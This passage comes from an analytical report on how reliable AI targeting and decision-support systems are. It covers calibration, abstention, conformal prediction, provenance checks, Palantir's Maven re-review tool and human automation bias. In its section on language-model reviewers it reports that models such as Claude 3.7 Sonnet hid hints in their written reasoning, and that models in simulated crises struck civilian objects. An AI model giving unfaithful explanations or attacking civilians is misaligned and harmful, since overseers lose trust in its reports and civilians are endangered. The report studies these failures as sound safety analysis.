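The last two rows give the chance that the software scores a random known target above a random unknown one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Twenty-five networks did better than one on both measures when trained with some real images, but worse at naming targets when trained with none. The drop from 0.82 to 0.80 is small enough that it could be chance. Networks that all learned from one simulator share its faults, so their agreement is not independent evidence that they are right.

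Results from other studies are also mixed. In Lehmann and colleagues' test, ensembles of five classifiers somewhat reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) under moderate cloud, but increased it for at least one network under the heaviest cloud. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of 3D object detection, found that ensembles were poorly calibrated even when conditions did not change.

### Detecting unfamiliar objects

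Software can also check whether an image resembles anything in its training set. A network reduces each image to a list of numbers, called features. One method measures the distance from a new image's features to those of the nearest training images, and rejects the image if the distance is too great. Flynn and colleagues instead rejected images whose features were weak overall.

A weapon needs a threshold, and at the one the researchers chose, the 25 networks handled only 74% of the test images correctly, despite the high score of 0.95. The 74% includes unknown targets that were correctly rejected. Many other unknown targets passed the check, and the software labelled them as one of two known types.

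*TriScore* (2026) compared methods on small photographs and handwritten digits, with some classes left out of training. Each threshold was set so that the software accepted 95% of the known objects. At that setting, the paper's own method also accepted an average of 50% of the unknown objects across four tests, and the rival methods highlighted in the paper did about as well. Results varied greatly with the type of image. With the ordinary confidence score as the check, the software accepted 12% of unknown digits but 70% of unknown objects in one set of photographs. These rates can't be applied to military vehicles, but they show that a high acceptance rate for familiar objects is a poor guide to the rate for unfamiliar ones.

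A detector that searches a whole scene can also fail by ignoring an unknown object. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual tests do not reveal these failures. If a weapon's software overlooks an unfamiliar kind of bus beside a launcher, the bus will not count in any estimate of civilian harm.

It is also hard to define "unfamiliar" in a useful way. An army wants its software to accept a tank under snow, which is a known object in a new condition, and to reject a combine harvester, which may be a new object even in perfect light. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested methods that adjust a network to changed conditions while it is running, and found that they struggled to accept known objects in new conditions while also rejecting new objects.

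### Abstaining below a threshold

The software can use any of these scores to decide when to abstain, giving no answer if its confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold should leave fewer answers, with a larger share of them correct.

There is a good theoretical case for letting recognition software decline to answer. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee accuracy under every change of conditions unless it assumes something about the change or may decline to answer. But the software has to decline in the right cases. In Lehmann and colleagues' test, leaving out the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy on clear images, but this benefit shrank to nothing as conditions got worse. Across the simulated conditions, about 10% of the test images were both unusually distorted and wrongly labelled with more than 90% confidence, so a rule that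 rejected answers below 90% confidence would have accepted all of these errors.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports a similar problem in cancer images from a hospital system that the software had not been trained on. In that study, temperature scaling made the software's stated confidence more accurate but did not make the software better at choosing which cases to leave out.

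A weapon can use something other than the network's own confidence to determine when not to attack. The daylight-trained detectors described earlier missed everyone in near-darkness, and a light meter would have shown that it was darker than in their training images. A rule that forbids camera-based attacks below a certain light level is crude, but it works even when the software gives a wrong answer a high confidence score.

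### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels instead of just one, with a mathematical guarantee. Engineers first choose an error rate, say 10%. They then take labelled images that were not used in training and score each one by subtracting the software's confidence in the true label from 1. With 999 images, they sort the scores and use the 900th smallest as the cut-off. For a new image, the set includes every label that scores at or below the cut-off.

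If the cut-off is 0.8, any label with at least 20% confidence is included. An image scored as launcher 55%, crane lorry 35% and bus 10% gets the set "launcher or crane lorry". The guarantee is that

P(the true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out the standard proof. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The result holds even for a poor network, though its sets will be larger. The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new image in among the calibration images would not change the probabilities.

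Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio applied the method to military radar in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (2024), using it to produce sets of possible targets when only a small amount of real data was available.

The 90% guarantee applies to all the sets taken together, so sets with a single label can be right less often. Suppose 1,000 images produce 600 sets with several labels, all containing the true one, and 400 sets with a single label, of which 300 are right. The true label is in 900 of the 1,000 sets, as promised, but the single-label sets are right only 75% of the time. A weapon programmed to attack when the set contains only "launcher" would be relying on those single-label sets.

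The guarantee is also an average over places. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) used satellite images of sites with 62 different functions. Standard sets, calibrated on images from one group of regions, contained the right function more than 90% of the time overall but fell short of 90% in the worst region. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tested a method designed for differences between regions on the same collection. Its sets contained the right function 88.6% of the time, close to the 90% target, and typically included about seven labels. The collection's categories include both hospitals and military facilities. A set containing both would be a good reason not to attack, but it would not verify what the building is.

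### Why war breaks the assumption

In war, new cases often differ from the calibration cases, partly because an enemy works to make them different. Even without enemy deception, a change in the mix of objects can make the guarantee fail. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the guarantee failed when researchers resampled their test images to make some classes more common, although the images themselves were the same.

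Suitable calibration images are also scarce. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) used pictures of 15 types of military vehicle, but found camouflaged examples of only seven, all from the web. It had ten validation images of each type. If an army calibrated each type separately on ten images, the lowest error rate it could guarantee for a type without including it in every set would be 1 in 11, or about 9%. To guarantee 1%, it would need at least 99 images of each type, taken in conditions like those of the attack.

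Error estimates calibrated on simulated images can be too small for real ones. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) tested software that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation, using 1,000 synthetic images to calibrate regions that should contain the true value 90% of the time. On real images, the regions would have had to be 1.2 to 13 times as large to reach that rate.

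Statisticians can give more weight to the calibration cases that look most like the new ones, or to the most recent cases. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes the conditions under which this works. To weight cases correctly by similarity, an army would have to know how the battlefield differs from its test range. Favoring recent cases suits gradual change, but an enemy can repaint a column of vehicles overnight. Fresh images from the front would be better, but someone would have to find out what each vehicle in them was.

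### A confident error on an unfamiliar object

The hardest case is a type of object that was missing from the training data but that the software labels a target with high confidence. For example, a lorry-mounted drilling rig may have a long mast that folds down over the cab. If the training set contained launchers and ordinary lorries but no drilling rigs, the software might label the rig a launcher with 97% confidence.

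Temperature scaling with a *T* of 1.7 lowers the rig's score from 97% to 89%, but it also lowers every real launcher that scored 97% to 89%. The other networks in an ensemble also label the rig a launcher, because they have all learned to look for a long object on top of a lorry. The check for unfamiliar objects does not flag the rig, because its features are close to a launcher's. If the threshold for abstaining is below 89%, the system still gives an answer. The conformal set contains only "launcher", and no set could have contained the right answer, because "drilling rig" is not one of the labels.

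Engineers can add drilling rigs to the training set as something to reject, as Flynn and colleagues did with three other types of object. This helps only with objects that somebody thought to include, so there is good reason to photograph a region's civilian vehicles before using the software there. Errors involving other objects have to be caught another way, such as by a different kind of sensor or a person who knows what local well-diggers drive.

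### What a weapon does when it abstains

When a decision-support system abstains, it can leave the case to an analyst, but a weapon already in the air still has to do something. Directive 3000.09 (DoD, 2023) requires a weapon that can't stay within its operating limits to break off the attack or ask an operator. The rule doesn't mention low confidence, so it would cover it only if commanders or designers made confidence one of those limits. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, points out that the directive now requires the military's measures to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will follow such rules, whereas the previous version said "ensure".

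The weapon can hold its attack while it circles and looks again. *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification* (Siahkali, Hou and Gupta, 2026) presents a way to do this within a fuel budget. The simulated vehicle follows a path that keeps every candidate target within reach for as long as possible and bends towards places where its sensors can best tell the candidates apart. It was more successful at identifying the right target than a version that only postponed the choice.

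The method assumes that exactly one candidate is the real target, as when a rescue drone searches for a single survivor among several heat sources, but a weapon may encounter a group of candidates with no target among them. The method also treats successive measurements as independent. If each look has a 10% chance of mistaking a lorry for a launcher, three independent looks will all be wrong once in 1,000 cases. But if the lorry's mast causes the mistake, all three looks may be wrong. Holding off for another look helps most when that look is from another side or with another sensor.

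Returning preserves the weapon and harms nobody at the target, but the weapon must be able to fly back on its remaining fuel and land safely with a live warhead. Many cheap attack drones can do neither.

When the software abstains, it can refer the case to a human operator, who may recognise the drilling rig at once. But this requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and the operator needs time. If the software examines 10,000 vehicles and abstains on 5% of them, it refers 500 cases. At a minute each, one operator would need more than eight hours.

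To abort an attack, the weapon can disarm itself or crash somewhere empty. It may not find an empty place in a town, so planners should choose the crash site before launch.

A weapon attacking ground targets that pose no immediate threat should by default abort when it can't get an answer. A ship's missile defence is different, because abstaining may let an incoming missile hit the crew.

An enemy can also cause abstentions on purpose. If a new paint pattern makes the software reject real launchers, the attacker loses targets, and commanders will have a reason to lower the threshold. Lowering it should require the same tests and approval as setting the original threshold.

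## Can a system check the reasons behind its own recommendation?

A confidence score, even a well-calibrated one, covers only the label the software gives an object. A recommendation to attack a barracks also depends on how old the building's record is, where the coordinates came from and whether the sources agree. A decision-support system can check some of these things before it shows anyone the target. An autonomous weapon can run similar checks on the data it carries, such as whether its search area contains a listed hospital, but it usually stores far less information to compare.

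### Fixed rules

The simplest check is an age limit. The software subtracts the date of the last observation from today's date and rejects the record if the difference is too large. It should not use the date of the last edit, because an edit can make an old record look new. Planners used seven-year-old imagery for the Minab site, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, so the record would have failed almost any age limit and been sent back for review.

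The rule should block the target outright, because commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike. It would need an exception for emergencies, and any officer who used it should have to record a reason.

A second kind of rule checks the target's coordinates against the no-strike list. If the target's position could be wrong by 10 metres and a clinic's by 30, and the weapon can harm people 100 metres away, the software should raise an alert whenever the two recorded points are within 140 metres of each other. For a large site such as a school, it should measure to the edge of the grounds instead of the centre. This rule could have caught the mistake at Kunduz, but not the one in Belgrade.

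Software can also flag conflicts, such as when one source lists a building as a barracks and another lists it as a school. It can compare only the sources it can read, and The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. Some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and a person to examine any anomalies. This might well have worked at Minab. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

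Fixed rules give the same answer for the same input, and an investigator can later establish which ones ran. But they catch only the errors somebody foresaw. A rule that looks for conflicts between sources also treats agreement as a good sign, without checking why the sources agree.

### Provenance records

A provenance record links each claim to the observation, document or calculation it came from, and links that source to its own origin. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format for such records in 2013.

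The claim that soldiers live in the barracks might come from a remark an analyst wrote in 2026. The analyst relied on a 2021 report, which was based on a 2019 photograph. A city map also marks the building as a barracks, but the mapmakers used the same photograph. Software that traces both sources back to their origin will find one seven-year-old photograph, while a reader of the target record would see two fairly recent sources.

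Provenance also helps after someone finds a mistake. If the photograph turns out to show the building next door, the software can list every claim that depends on it, including claims about other targets. In Belgrade, a provenance record could have shown reviewers that their check was circular.

The chain should include the software's own output, so that nobody counts a high ranking in Maven as separate evidence of what a site is.

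Secrecy makes complete chains of sources hard to build, because an intelligence agency may not want to reveal which informant supplied a report. The agency could give each informant a code number, so that software could detect when two reports came from the same person without identifying them. But two informants who had heard the same rumour would have different numbers, so the software could mistake their reports for independent evidence.

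Cryptography can protect provenance records from tampering. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026), a manuscript about detecting synthetic images and recordings, describes a signed list of a file's origin and edits. A mathematical fingerprint ties the list to the file, so a later change to the file breaks the match. However, a screen capture removes the list, and an insider with a stolen signing key can forge one.

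A valid signature also shows only that an image is authentic, not that it is up to date. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes satellite images showing that the Minab school building was still part of the military compound in 2013. A signed image from that year would pass every cryptographic test but mislead a planner in 2026 about whether the building was still part of the compound.

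### What a second source adds

The value of a source can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the source is to report a barracks when the building is one than when it isn't. If a source reports "barracks" for 90% of real barracks and for 10% of other buildings, its likelihood ratio is 9. The calculation is

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

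If the odds are 1 to 1 before any report, a report that multiplies them by 9 makes them 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A second, independent report that also multiplies them by 9 makes them 81 to 1, or about 99%.

If the second source copied the first, it would have reported "barracks" whatever the building was. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability stays at 90%. A target that needed 95% certainty would pass with two independent sources but fail with one source and a copy, even though the two files might look the same on a screen.

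Often nobody knows whether one source copied the other. The table shows how the probability that the building is a barracks, after two matching reports, depends on the chance that the second report copied the first.

| Chance that the second source copied the first | Probability that the building is a barracks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 96.7% |
| 50% | 94.0% |
| 100% | 90.0% |

Even a 50% chance that one record was copied from another lowers confidence in the target below 95%. American target records may have this problem. SAN reports that the old intelligence behind the Iran strikes came from both MIDB and MARS, and because MARS takes in MIDB's records, agreement between the two may not be independent corroboration.

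Public information is more promising. Maven cross-references open sources with closed ones, probably including DIA's databases, according to Defense One (2026). A school's own website would be independent of a military file about the same building and could contradict it, which would be more useful than another source that agreed. If an independent report that the building is a school were as strong as the original report that it is a barracks, it would bring the odds of a barracks from 9 to 1 back to even.

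A formula that assumes independence can hide this problem. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva use one to combine several authenticity checks. With full weight on each check, two scores of 0.9 become 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.99. They argue that signatures, watermarks and other checks work differently enough to count as independent, which is a fair approximation for their purpose. But an army that used the formula on two reports from one informant could get the same 0.99 from a single source. A failed check also can't reduce the total, because a score of zero leaves it unchanged.

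The manuscript proposes a minimum probability that the evidence is authentic: 95% for strikes in populated areas and 85% for strikes in uninhabited ones. A strike could therefore meet the minimum while the building's present use remained in doubt.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In the 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a more ambitious check for autonomous weapons. His "ethical governor" is software that sits between the part of the weapon that proposes an attack and the part that fires.

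Engineers encode the law of war and the rules of engagement as prohibitions and obligations. The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition forbids it and at least one obligation, such as an order to destroy a certain kind of target, requires it. It then searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that would carry out the attack with acceptable harm to civilians. If there isn't one, the weapon does not fire.

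One of Arkin's simulations was based on an event in Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces saw a group of Taliban at a cemetery but did not attack. In the simulation, the governor blocks the strike because of the cemetery. It can do so because the simulation supplies the facts that the people are Taliban and the place is a cemetery. If the cemetery were missing from the map, the same rules could permit the strike.

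Arkin's design requires the weapon to first identify its target with enough certainty, but other components make that identification, and the governor treats their output as correct. Given the Minab record, the governor would have received "Guard naval facility" with no school listed at those coordinates, so even flawless reasoning would not have changed the result.

Arkin was mainly worried about soldiers who know the facts but break the rules out of fear or anger, and a governor might still prevent some of those crimes. But it could make a false premise more dangerous if commanders took its approval as evidence that the facts were right. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI in decision-support systems can amplify faulty intelligence it did not create.

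### Language models as reviewers

Language models can interpret free-text remarks that fixed rules can't. A model might flag play markings on a naval base as odd, even though nobody had written a rule about them. It is less clear how well a model can find faults in a recommendation it helped write.

In 2025 Ken Tsui tested 14 open non-reasoning models on errors placed either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier text. The models often missed in their own text the kinds of error they could correct in a user's message, and this "blind spot" rate averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the effect, which suggests that the models could correct themselves but did not. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length, correct themselves more readily.

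The result supports having a separate session do the review, with the recommendation presented as somebody else's work. Using another company's model might help further, though models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

A 2024 research review by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University found little support for the idea that language models can generally correct themselves through prompting alone, but good results when reliable external feedback was available. When a model writes a computer program, running the program provides that feedback. For a target record, the feedback has to come from something like a new image or a person who knows the town.

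A model's explanation is also weak evidence of how it reached its answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions and examining the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Similarly, a model might list the walls and guard posts in an image as its reasons for calling a site a base, when its answer actually came from an old label in the file.

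Reviewers can test whether the model's answer depends on a label by removing the label and running the model again. If the answer changes from "naval base" to "unclear", it depended mostly on the label, even if the model's explanation gave other reasons. The test takes little effort and requires no access to the model's internals, but it doesn't show whether the label was true.

A model may also fail to apply a rule that it could state. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose targets for imaginary states. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 all attacked civilian objects. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The models were commercial or open versions that had not been adapted for military use, and Drinkall did not ask them to review target records. Still, the results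 are a good reason to keep the no-strike check as a fixed rule rather than leave it to a model's discretion.

Companies have since replaced these models, and newer ones may review their own work much better. Nobody appears to have published a test of any language model on target records with known errors, so an army would have to run such a test before relying on a model.

### Palantir's re-review tool

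The best-known attempt to build such a reviewer into a working system is the re-review function that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike. According to an unnamed person cited in the Los Angeles Times, it checks for "factors that would disqualify a target" and for inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed, and it has already found "some anomalies".

The tool was one of dozens of changes that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These last two changes may matter more than the software, because they bring in evidence that was not in the old record.

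Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases. If the tool flags a school in one planning session and nobody updates MIDB, the error could reappear in another system or a later war. Pentagon officials say Maven doesn't remove targets by itself, so a person has to act on each flag. Some defence officials still worry that outdated intelligence could lead to more deadly mistakes.

"Some anomalies" is not a measure of performance. Take the earlier illustration of 1,000 seven-year-old records, of which 68 are wrong. A tool that found five of the 68 would have caught some anomalies and left 63 wrong records in place. Suppose instead that it found 80% of the wrong records and mistakenly flagged 5% of the sound ones:

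| | Wrong records | Sound records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 47 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 885 |

Staff would have 101 flags to investigate, about half of them justified. About 1.6% of the records without a flag would be wrong, compared with 6.8% of all records before the check. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited by Al-Monitor (2026), estimated that the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. At this rate, that would produce 30 to 50 flags a day, which would be a manageable workload.

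It isn't publicly known how many records the tool has examined, how many of its flags were right, how many errors it missed or whether any flag stopped a strike. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's overall performance in the Iran war.

A fair test would mix records with known errors among sound ones and count how many of the errors the tool found. It should leave out the Minab record, because Palantir built the tool with that case in mind. It should also include sites whose use has changed but which look the same from above, since a tool that spots football pitches well may still miss a clinic inside an old barracks.

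### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Claude is also available to Maven's users. According to *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), people familiar with the operations said Claude was working well and had become central to the effort, but they gave no accuracy figures. By then Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

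Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports some lethal American military operations, but he objected to using AI for mass surveillance of American citizens and to using it in fully autonomous weapons before the technology is reliable. When talks over these limits failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave military contractors six months to stop working with it. President Trump told federal agencies to stop as well. The two sides soon resumed talks but were in a legal battle in May, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026).

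In its public reply, the Pentagon has addressed who makes the decision. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and added that AI was "not making lethal decisions". A Centcom spokesman told Manson that AI initially screens data so that analysts can concentrate on verification.

Hegseth's answer doesn't address Amodei's objection, because a system can be unreliable even when a person approves its output. If AI gives analysts more time to verify, as the spokesman said, that would be a good argument for using it. But officials involved in the Minab inquiry said some Centcom staff had relied on Maven too much, which suggests that at least part of the time saved was not spent checking.

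Anthropic's position also has a gap, because its limit on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the Minab strike, which people approved with the help of a decision-support system. The word "reliable" needs a definition too, since a weapon that recognised every building correctly from its sensors could still attack a school if its operators loaded the wrong coordinates.

### Why inputs can't certify themselves

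These failures have a general explanation. Two towns could have identical target records even though the listed building is still a barracks in one and has become a school in the other. Software that examines only the record must treat both towns alike, so if it approves an attack on the barracks, it also approves an attack on the school.

In terms of probability, let *H* be the claim that the building is a barracks, *D* the data in the record and *R* the result of a check that uses only *D*. Then

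P(*H* | *D*, *R*) = P(*H* | *D*)

Once *D* is known, the result adds nothing. Running the check ten times, or running ten different checks of this kind, doesn't change that.

This argument is correct, but it applies only to someone who has already worked out everything that *D* implies. A real planner with 1,000 records has not done so, and a check may reveal a contradiction the records already contained. False records also often differ from true ones, because they are older or their coordinates don't match the address. The argument covers only the errors that leave no such trace.

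The software may also have information from outside the record, such as that 7% of records this old are wrong. That figure is useful, but it must come from an earlier audit of real sites, and it doesn't identify which records are wrong.

No amount of checking can give certainty, because every new observation is itself an input, but the law doesn't demand certainty. A new observation can still change how likely a claim is to be true, because it could have turned out differently if the claim were false.

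An officer who reads only the target folder is in no better position than software that does the same. Albergotti reports that reviewers of the Minab site would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. He also writes that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the images could have prevented it. Nobody has tested that claim on the software in use at the time. His examples support the narrower conclusion that a system allowed to search for new evidence can do better than a person who isn't.

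### When someone has to look again

Internal checks are most useful for errors that leave a contradiction or gap in the stored data. The table separates these from errors that require outside evidence to detect.

| Error | What an internal check can do | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped coordinates | Find a mismatch with the address or an earlier entry | A measurement, if the entries conflict |
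| Two sources with one origin | Count them once, if the provenance record is complete | An independent source |
| Sources that disagree | Flag the conflict | An observation that can settle it |
| Old record | Flag its age | A recent observation of the site |
| Changed use, with every entry still agreeing | Nothing beyond a warning about age | Evidence of present use |
| Protected site missing from every list | Nothing | Reports from outside, or a search of the area |
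| Civilians who have just arrived | Nothing | A look shortly before impact |

A new observation is worth making when a possible result would change the decision. In the barracks example with a single source, the probability that the building is still a barracks is 90%, and an attack might require 95%. A new image might show signs of a school in 80% of cases where the building has become one, and in 2% of cases where it is still a barracks. If the image shows no such signs, the probability rises to about 98%, which meets the requirement. If it does show them, the probability falls to 18%.

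The observation also has to help show whether pupils or soldiers use the building. An image taken at night or during the school holidays might look the same in either case. Its likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, and the probability would stay near 90%, even though the record would now contain a photograph from the day before. In that case, planners should observe the building at another time of day or use another kind of source before they count the site as checked.

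## How often do human reviewers catch a wrong recommendation?

A new photograph of the barracks helps only if the reviewer notices signs of a school and is willing to contradict the software. Reviewers' catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations they reject. No armed force appears to have published this figure for its targeting staff, so the evidence comes from experiments, in which researchers know which recommendations are wrong.

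People who use a decision-support system can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which is to reject its advice even when the advice is good. Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some people in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid overlooked problems when it failed to alert them, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

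### Changing a correct answer

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot said when it introduced itself that it could be wrong, but nobody told the participants that its answers were random.

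| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The robot agreed or disagreed at random, but when it agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident. Similarly, a reviewer who relies on the same outdated record as the software may become more confident in a shared mistake.

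The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They were taking a memory test, so they couldn't recheck the evidence, and they never learned which answers were right. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If it had been right 90% of the time, changing their answers would usually have been sensible.

### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied advice that people could check against what they had seen. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

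Participants changed their answer 23% of the time, but this is not an error rate because some of the changes corrected a mistake. Most participants also did poorly at the task. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 right answers, when guessing would have given 2.5.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains officers. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants, all aged 25 or under with some university education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the researchers estimated that cadets had an 8.3% chance of switching to a wrong answer when the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

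These figures correspond to catch rates of about 92% and 82%, but both may be too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, their total of 516 trials for the cadets is close to the number of all easy trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% is 519), and the civilians' total of 1,592 fits the same pattern. If they did count all of these trials, the totals include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. Those people had no reason to switch, so the analysis would count them as resisting the wrong advice.

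The cadets probably resisted wrong advice better than the civilians. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so wrong advice should have contradicted them more often and given them more chances to switch. The reason they did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped but say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The two surveys were also three years apart.

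### Military participants who distrusted the software

The largest of the military experiments found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a decision-support system used in targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage.

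*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

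The result is good evidence that military staff don't automatically defer to software. But approving fewer recommendations doesn't show that they catch the wrong ones, since a reviewer who rejected a third of all recommendations at random would also approve fewer.

Trainee officers in an Australian study seem to have ignored the software altogether. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 81 trainees watched video clips and played a gunner protecting a patrol. In each clip a person approached with a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainees were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels, right or wrong, like those recognition software produces, and others had none.

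The labels made no significant difference, though with only 81 participants the experiment can't rule out a small effect. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) suggests that the trainees may have disregarded the labels because the researchers had warned them that some could be wrong. The trainees decided correctly 77.6% of the time in clear clips and 69.4% in blurred ones.

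The trainees ignored the labels but still made mistakes. In clear clips, the researchers' model gives a 94% chance of a correct decision when a person in military clothing carried a rifle, but only 32% when the person carried a harmless object, an unusually shaped camera. So about two-thirds of the trainees would have shot someone holding a camera. Correct labels did not measurably improve decisions, and the trainees were usually confident even when they were wrong.

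*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI and human advisers in military ethical decisions, also found some evidence of distrust. Participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none said they had followed its advice blindly. This is weaker evidence about targeting, because people may doubt a machine's moral judgment and still accept its identification of a building as a barracks.

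Kahn and colleagues also report a high rate of distrust, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. The counting problem makes these figures hard to use, because some trials counted as rejections may be ones in which the person already had the right answer and kept it.

### What reviewers do to 1,000 recommendations

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the wrong ones reject 30 and approve 20. If they also reject 10% of the 950 correct ones, they lose 95 real targets. They then approve 875 recommendations, of which 2.3% are wrong, compared with 5% before review.

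In general, let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *r* the share of right recommendations that reviewers reject. Then

share of approved targets that are wrong = *w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)]

| Reviewers | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, approved | Right, rejected | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
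| Catch 60%, reject 10% of right ones | 30 | 20 | 95 | 2.3% |
| Catch 60%, reject 60% of right ones | 30 | 20 | 570 | 5.0% |
| Catch 84%, reject 16% of right ones | 42 | 8 | 152 | 1.0% |

A catch rate means little by itself. The reviewers in the third row catch as many errors as those in the second, but only because they reject 60% of all recommendations, right or wrong. The targets they approve are no more likely to be correct than if nobody had reviewed them.

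In the last row, reviewers judge each target for themselves and are right 84% of the time, whatever the software recommends. That figure is borrowed from the Army analysts who were compared with Maven. The reviewers approve only eight wrong targets, but 152 of their 194 rejections are mistaken. For planned strikes, it would still be a mistake for a commander to tell them to object less often, because staff can usually re-examine a wrongly rejected building the next day.

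People working without software also make mistakes, so a fair comparison has to count them. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. If the people got 10% of their targets wrong, they would produce ten wrong targets a year. The software would produce 18,250 recommendations a year. If 5% were wrong and reviewers caught 60% of those, 365 wrong targets would remain. If the army attacked every approved target, each attack would be less likely to be a mistake than under the human-led process, but there would be about 36 times as many mistaken attacks.

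### What changes the catch rate

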